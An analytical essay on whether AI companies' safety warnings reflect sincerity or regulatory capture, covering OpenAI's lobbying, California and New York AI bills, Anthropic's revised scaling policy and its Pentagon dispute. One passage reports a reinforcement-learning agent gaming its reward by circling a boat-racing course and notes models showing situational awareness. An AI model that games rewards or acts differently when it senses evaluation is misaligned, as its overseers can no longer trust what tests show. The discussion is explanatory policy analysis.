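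Altman also raised the risk of burdening small companies before anyone accused him of wanting that. He said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and that Congress should leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. When Kennedy asked whether he would like to run the agency, Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people.

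The senators were unusually friendly. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The article argued that the licensing proposal was not ready. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, did not want a new agency. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, rather than the underlying technology.

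In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that he owned no shares in OpenAI, that a nonprofit controlled the company, and that its investors' profits were capped. Still, he ran a company that had just taken a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and a chief executive can want his company to win without owning any of it. The tests he proposed would also have burdened OpenAI less than they might seem to, since it had already spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

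Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories, listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Microsoft executives signed, including the chief technology officer, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the following month that he was not at all worried about AGI. No leaders from Meta signed.

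The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) recalled that Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter in March asking for a pause in AI development. The May statement called for no specific action. This is probably why so many people could sign it, but it also meant that a company's chief executive could sign and keep training larger models without breaking his word, so his signature is weak evidence of sincerity. The academics' signatures are better evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, since most of them had no AI company to promote, but they don't show what Altman or Amodei wanted from Congress.

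### How regulatory capture would work

Complying with a rule often costs a large company about as much as a small one. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $20 million, which would probably close. The large company might therefore welcome the law and exaggerate the danger of AI to get it passed.

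Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned the senators about rules that look strict, change very little at the big companies, and keep out "the little players". Blumenthal added that an agency with no scientists of its own would be helpless, because the companies' experts would "run circles around 'em". Such an agency would have to ask the companies it regulates what the rules should be, which makes Altman's offer to recommend people look slightly more self-interested.

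If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up pays nothing. A company with revenue of $510 million pays about 2% of it, which is twenty times the large company's share but probably not ruinous. The exemption therefore removes most of the incentive for regulatory capture, but some remains because a growing rival starts paying just as it becomes a serious competitor.

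A company's resistance to rules that bind it is only weak evidence of regulatory capture, because nearly every company resists such rules and some bills deserve resistance. Cases where a company supports a law are more informative, because we can ask whether the law would have burdened its smaller rivals.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Eight months before the Senate hearing, OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Officials were considering whether to classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would have imposed strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could put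 it to high-risk uses.

OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems producing text or images that people could mistake for human work, saying that rules on labelling AI content would be enough. It wanted exceptions in employment and education too, so that a system that drafted job descriptions or exam questions would not count as high risk. It also asked to be able to make safety updates quickly, without waiting for a long official assessment, which seems fair.

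OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave providers of powerful models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category and had commented at the request of policymakers. In May, while touring the world to call for regulation, Altman had said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he soon took this back.

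Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the paper as a request to let OpenAI regulate itself. He pointed out that the company boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI's defenders could reply that Altman asked the Senate for strict rules on much more powerful models, whereas the European dispute was about products such as GPT-3. Wanting licences for those models and light rules for existing products is consistent, but it is also convenient for a company that sells such products and has yet to build the more powerful models.

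The European episode supports the capture theory. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky use, such as screening job applicants, rather than on those that build the general model. Perrigo notes that the builders are often the larger companies. Under this approach, a small firm that bought a model from OpenAI to screen applicants would pay to comply with those duties. That is closer to shifting costs onto customers than onto rivals, but smaller companies pay either way.

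### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the companies' first real chance in the United States to support binding rules on catastrophic risk. It covered models that used enormous computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

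OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Meta was particularly worried that developers who publish their models for anyone to modify might be liable for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his own company, xAI.

Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. This can be seen as careful lawmaking, or as a company weakening a bill and then endorsing it only tentatively. Newsom vetoed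 the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so left out small developers, whose models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was less demanding. It requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

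New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. After amendments in 2026, its main duties and revenue threshold are close to California's. By the time Hochul signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic had both expressed support, though they said they would prefer a single federal law.

| Law or proposal | Company positions | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
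| US licensing agency (proposed in 2023) | OpenAI proposed it; IBM opposed a new agency | Developers of the most capable models |
| EU AI Act (drafts of 2022–23) | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted lighter duties for general-purpose systems | General developers under the stricter drafts; companies applying AI under the approach Google and Microsoft wanted |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train |
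| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI accepted it after it passed; Google and Meta did not publicly support it | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |

The capture theory fits the American bills poorly. All three state bills exempted small developers or spared them the heaviest duties, and the companies with most to gain from a law that crushed start-ups mostly opposed them. OpenAI's record also doesn't look like that of a company using fear to obtain regulation. It asked for a strict law when no bill existed, opposed the first serious bill, and accepted legislation once the requirements had become mild. That record fits better with the charge of moral cover, or with an ordinary company that is truly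 worried about the distant future and wants to avoid regulation until then.

Anthropic is the only one of the four whose support came early enough to need explaining. Supporters of the capture theory can point out that SB 53 mostly requires documents of a kind Anthropic already published, so the law required little new work from Anthropic and would require more from a large rival that had been less careful. This is a fair point, but it differs from the original charge, because a law that makes OpenAI, Google and Meta publish their safety practices does not protect Anthropic from start-ups. One would also expect a company to support such a law if it believed in a race to the top and was tired of waiting for its rivals to join in.

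A critic could still argue that regulation raises costs for exempt start-ups indirectly. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because these are cheaper than buying access from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a law makes large companies less willing to publish such models, an exempt start-up will have to buy from the frontier companies. This was a more serious worry with SB 1047, which could have made developers liable for harm, than with SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. No exemption based on revenue would fix the problem, because it affects start-ups as customers of the large companies rather than as developers.

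### Money in elections

Companies can also oppose regulation by spending money on elections. In August 2025, donors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), with commitments of more than $100 million. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group wants a single national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs that year, starting with $20 million for one in California.

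In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation fits the capture theory, in which a company buys the regulators it wants, but a company that sincerely wanted safeguards would also donate after its opponents had raised five times as much. The sum was also small for Anthropic, less than a day's revenue even at its pace at the end of 2025. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, more than seven times that pace.

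The spending is more revealing about the industry as a whole. If AI companies and their investors expected to profit from safety regulation, most of their political money would support it, and in 2025 most of it went the other way. Brockman's donation is particularly awkward for the idea that OpenAI warns of danger in order to be regulated. (It is also awkward for OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that the company said it supported.)

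### Clark, Sacks and the creature in the dark

The best-known argument about Anthropic's motives began with a speech that Jack Clark, one of its founders, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025. In the speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find a real creature. He adds that some people are spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

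Clark's evidence is less dramatic than his imagery. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score more by driving the boat in circles and hitting the same targets, repeatedly setting it on fire and never finishing the race. He thinks today's language models have the same problem, because the rewards used to train them only roughly match what developers want. He also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed many more signs of situational awareness, meaning that it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems had also begun to write substantial parts of the code for their successors, though he did not think they were improving themselves yet.

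The boat illustrates a real difficulty well, but it falls well short of supporting the claim that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed. Clark says in a preamble that whether the models are truly self-aware makes no difference to his fears or his policy ideas, and that what scares him is behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict. That position is more defensible than the one in the speech, where he tells listeners that they are guaranteed to lose if they don't believe the creature is real.

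His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and other groups, and the public to force the companies to publish information. He wanted people worried about jobs to demand economic data, those worried about children or mental health to demand monitoring, and those worried about AI systems with the wrong goals to demand details about that.

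Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch also quotes him as saying the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack perplexing. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced a national standard. He compared the law to labelling food or medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. According to The Decoder, he also hoped that modest rules now would prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that, in his view, had damaged nuclear power.

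Sacks could have quoted a passage from the speech to support his case. Clark says there will surely be some crisis, that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that people like him should have policy ideas ready. He also thinks their best chance is to share their worries with many more people. So Anthropic does have a strategy of using public concern to get laws passed, and Clark describes it openly. But every campaign for safer cars or cleaner water also uses public concern this way. To show that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, Sacks would need to show that the laws would hurt its smaller competitors. The law at the centre of the quarrel mainly burdens Anthropic and a few companies of similar size.

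Sacks has a stronger case about the number of laws. A start-up that sells in fifty states may have to check fifty statutes even if it is exempt from all of them, and legislators who have passed one AI law may find it easier to pass another with a lower threshold. Anthropic did encourage states to act when Congress would not. But calling it principally responsible overstates its role, because state legislators, parents' groups and unions were already trying to get such laws passed.

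Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also thought the claim of regulatory capture was convenient for people in the White House who wanted AI to move faster, and for some of Anthropic's rivals. This is one journalist's impression, but the feud gives it some support. A company that wanted only profit would have had good reason to stay friendly with the administration, as Anthropic's competitors did. Anthropic later had a much more serious conflict with the Pentagon.

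Albergotti also reports a criticism from Liron Shapira, who campaigns about AI danger and accepts that the fear is real. Shapira says that by working on a possibly unsolvable problem while building AI, Anthropic makes the problem look manageable, and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. If he is right, then because Anthropic is still operating, its warnings reassure people, which is the opposite of the effect Sacks describes.

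### The licensing dispute of August 2026

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", although Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker also blamed Amodei for making the public dislike AI, which he thought was increasing opposition to data centres and might cost the United States its lead. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and soon afterwards described the kind of agency he feared as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

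Amodei replied at length on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the laws it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have such exemptions. He thought libertarians in Silicon Valley assume all regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere assume it restrains corporate power, and that the effect depends on the rule.

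Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models require so much computing power to train and run, and his critics could use this concession. He said open-weight models only partly solve the problem, since somebody still has to pay for the computers. He wanted rules that would allow such models while addressing their particular risks.

Sacks's case against licensing doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If companies need permission to release models, they will have to wait for it. An agency with the power to refuse can be slow, timid or politically biased, and its mistakes affect everyone at once. He also argued that China would not adopt the same constraints. He objected mainly that AI is too powerful for a few organisations to control, and a licence, even one with an exemption for start-ups, leaves control of the most capable models with licence holders.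 Sacks's own side was responsible when the government switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June, but the shutdown still gives some reason to take his case seriously.

The argument for a licence is that some mistakes can't be corrected after release. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, suing its developer later is a poor remedy. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 require companies to publish what they claim to do, but don't let anyone stop them. Someone who believes the warnings should therefore find the state laws inadequate and want an authority that can refuse a licence. On this view, the companies are suspect because the laws they have been willing to support are so weak.

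Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He admitted that food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow than for family restaurants, but said that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules. He also said that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because anyone with a modest loan can open a restaurant. The car industry, which he also mentions, is a closer parallel. It is concentrated mainly because factories are expensive, and safety rules have had little effect on that.

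Anthropic was a slightly odd target for Sacks's accusation about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had publicly asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and had said he would be "enthusiastic" about it. Amodei's best-known proposal, made the following month, was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

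The distraction charge depends on attention being scarce. If legislators and journalists spend their time on extinction, they have less time for biased hiring software, fraud or the treatment of workers. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this argument: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with the editorial).

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a former Google manager, has made a sharper version of this criticism. In interviews in 2023 she said that the people issuing these warnings could stop the work themselves, so calling on others to act was disingenuous. She also objected to reserving the word "existential" for dangers to everyone. She argued that AI was already doing serious harm to low-paid workers, Black people and others with little power, and that waiting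 for a threat to the most privileged people meant treating those harms as if they did not count. In her view, talk of extinction lets companies define the problem, and they choose a future one that only they seem qualified to solve.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the charge in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme. They saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

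The participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". If catastrophic headlines reduced other worries, experiments of this size had a good chance of detecting it.

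But these experiments measured what people said they were worried about soon after reading headlines. A participant can easily be very worried about two things at once, whereas a legislative committee has limited hearings, staff and bills. A senator could be as concerned as ever about biased hiring software and still spend the year on licensing superintelligence. The experiments also can't show the effects of years of coverage, or whether lobbyists use the distant danger to postpone rules on present ones. They answer *Nature*'s worry about the public fairly well, but provide little evidence on Whittaker's worry about who has power over the agenda.

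At the 2023 hearing, senators asked about local news, elections, copyright, children, privacy and languages other than English far more than they asked about losing control of AI. When Altman explained his licensing scheme to Senator Mazie Hirono, he also suggested requiring labels on AI-generated images, and she replied that Congress did not need a licensing scheme for that. These senators seemed quite able to think about both kinds of harm, though one hearing, held two weeks before the extinction statement, is only a little evidence about legislators. In his speech, Clark called AI a creature, but he also told AI experts to spend less time on cyberweapons and self-improving systems and more time listening to what worries other people.

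The best evidence for the distraction charge comes from Europe. In 2022 OpenAI asked officials there to remove some uses of AI in hiring and education from the strictest rules in a proposed law. In 2023, while negotiations over that law continued, its chief executive asked the Senate to license models that did not yet exist. Companies may find it much easier to accept rules about future models than about the products they are selling. But the distraction argument can also serve a company's interests. At the Senate hearing, IBM's representative argued against a new agency partly because Congress should not slow down "regulation to address real risks right now". IBM wanted those rules to apply to particular uses of AI, not to the technology itself.

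Researchers could test more directly whether the charge holds for legislators by counting the hearings, amendments and enforcement staff that went to present harms before and after May 2023, and comparing legislatures where extinction became a major topic with those where it did not. If work on present harms fell only where extinction became a major topic, Whittaker would have strong evidence. If work on present harms and work on extinction rose together, as they might once politicians take an interest in AI at all, the warnings may even have helped.

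## Anthropic's pause pledge and its Pentagon contract

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its main safety policy and gave up a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. On the same day Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and Hegseth gave him until the end of the week to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. Keeping the pledge or the limits could have cost the company a great deal of money.

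### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more (Anthropic, 2026).

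According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge did not depend on what rivals did.

The pledge had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, which is some of the better evidence for a race to the top.

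### What version 3.0 changed

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that could do AI research. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, even with a powerful state's backing, could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, log and analyse its important development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish reports for outsiders to review.

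The industry's list consists of results, while Anthropic's consists mostly of activities. A company could complete every activity, still be unable to show that its model was safe, and carry on under version 3.0. The gap is smaller for less capable systems. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known types of chemical and biological weapons, and on sabotage by AI systems.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, which it sets out in an appendix. Suppose it builds a model above the AI research threshold in January:

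- If its nearest rival is two years behind, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all its close rivals can make strong safety arguments for their own models, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- If one rival is two months behind and careless, it promises no delay.

The last case is the one Anthropic is worried about. The company argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But a careless rival sets the pace under the new policy too, because Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies as soon as that rival gets close. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

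The company took on some new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge in it when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It must also publish a safety roadmap, though it describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

### Was the pledge cheap talk?

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic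 thought that no company could meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

It is hard to measure how dangerous a model is, but a company that cannot tell could stop as easily as continue, and Anthropic had chosen caution when it could do so without much sacrifice. The argument from impossibility is weaker still. A developer that pledges to pause if it can't make its models safe should expect to pause when it discovers that it can't, but Anthropic treated that discovery as a reason to change the pledge.

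Anthropic's best reason is that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe. This is premise 3, and someone who accepts it would not want Anthropic to pause alone. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, but it then hoped that governments would see the danger by the time the later thresholds arrived, and they mostly had not. The 2023 pledge therefore depended partly on governments seeing the danger, and it would have been more candid to say then that the pledge would lapse if they didn't.

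Karnofsky, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic had more or less told people the pledge was conditional. It could always revise the policy, and it had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". His defence answers the charge of breaking a promise fairly well. It also means that the pledge was always more conditional than many people thought, and Anthropic presumably gained some trust and some recruits from people who believed it was firmer.

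Critics say that a promise dropped when it starts to constrain the company was never a real commitment. The strict version of this criticism overlooks that Anthropic spent money and effort on safeguards it might otherwise have postponed. The company also changed the policy before it had to choose, since it says the situation in which it would have to pause while others carried on "has not yet arisen". Announcing in advance that you won't keep a promise is better than breaking it in a crisis. But withdrawing a promise when it looks likely to be tested still leaves it unkept, and shows the people relying on it roughly what it was worth.

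The revision is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity than the critics suggest, because a company that believes its warnings and accepts premise 3 would probably have made it too. Suppose that 70% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would drop such a pledge as keeping it required greater sacrifices. An observer who began at even odds should then lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 44%. The revision is much stronger evidence about how much Anthropic will sacrifice to keep a unilateral promise. Anthropic kept the 2023 pledge while safeguards came "at reasonable costs", in its phrase, and withdrew it once it expected that keeping it would mean losing its place at the frontier.

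By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company can still pause when it chooses, as it did with some of its riskier training that summer, but it now promises to do so in far fewer circumstances.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked closely together before their dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed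 them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The military terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei gave practical reasons for keeping them in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

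Anthropic was not refusing to help fight wars. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

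Anthropic could not police the two limits it insisted on either. They were contract terms, and once the Pentagon had a model, the company could not see what users asked it or switch it off, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

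### From the President's post to the appeals court

President Trump replied the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs began cutting off access within days.

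Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two separate laws. Anthropic sued over one designation in California and over the other in Washington, which is why it has since both won and lost in court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in question covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's own conduct also suggested that it saw little risk. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, writing "I think we are very close here". The ruling did not oblige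 the Pentagon to use Claude. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the two laws. The law at issue in Washington covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's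 "noble intentions" but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Washington ruling matters beyond this contract because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. If so, any company that sells to the Pentagon will have to consider whether it could lose more than one contract over a safeguard.

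On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

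### What the refusal cost and what it brought in

| Item | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The contract's ceiling |
| A partner that switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration | Its contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year | Undisputed in court, though the share of the contract lost is unclear |
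| Business customers that asked Anthropic about the government's measures | More than 100 | A count of worried customers, not lost ones |
| Revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | A fall of 50–100% | Anthropic's forecast if all the measures took full effect |
| Total revenue in 2026 | A fall of "multiple billions of dollars" | The same forecast |
| Business lost so far | Billions of dollars | Anthropic's claim, as Adevărul reports it |
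| Users and recruits gained | Unknown | Conjecture |

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which was about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 and less than 0.2% by August 2026. The company raised about 400 times the contract's full value in its share sale.

The larger figures are less certain. Anthropic forecast multibillion-dollar losses while asking a court for protection from them, so it had a reason not to underestimate them, and the California injunction then blocked much of what it feared. No court has checked Anthropic's later claim that it has already lost billions. The company also had a reason to disclose risks in its prospectus, because omitting a known one could expose it to lawsuits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in the prospectus of "significant reputational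 harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so the dispute did not cripple the company. But new models could account for all of that growth, so it doesn't show whether the dispute helped or hurt. On the morning after the listing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk while its shares were falling towards their offer price. New shares often swing widely in their first days, so his remark may not have caused the fall.

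The gains are even harder to measure. Some people thought better of Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported it in court, and the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians asked for the rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The refusal probably also attracted some customers who dislike surveillance and some engineers who would rather not build weapons. But nobody seems to have published figures that separate its effect on users or recruitment from everything else that happened to Anthropic that year.

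The company's warnings have also been used against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier models. When a company warns that its product could be catastrophic, it becomes easier for a government to call that product a risk.

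### How strong a signal it was

This is the closest real case to the invented company that turns down a large contract on safety grounds. The cost that matters for judging sincerity is the one Anthropic expected when it decided. By 26 February Hegseth had made his threat in person. Suppose Anthropic's leaders thought there was a one in three chance that he would carry it out, and that the company would lose $3 billion if he did. Their expected loss was then $1 billion, five times the value of the contract. A company that didn't care about the two limits would have had little reason to risk that.

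Michael offered a different explanation in the memorandum that justified the designation, writing that Anthropic had been using the negotiations for its own public relations. This is the advertising theory again, and we can test it against his emails with Amodei. If the refusal had been for show, we might expect Anthropic to be more flexible in private than in public. But Amodei had held to the same two limits in private since at least December, and the judge described the private negotiations as respectful throughout. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon leave quietly, which would have brought less publicity.

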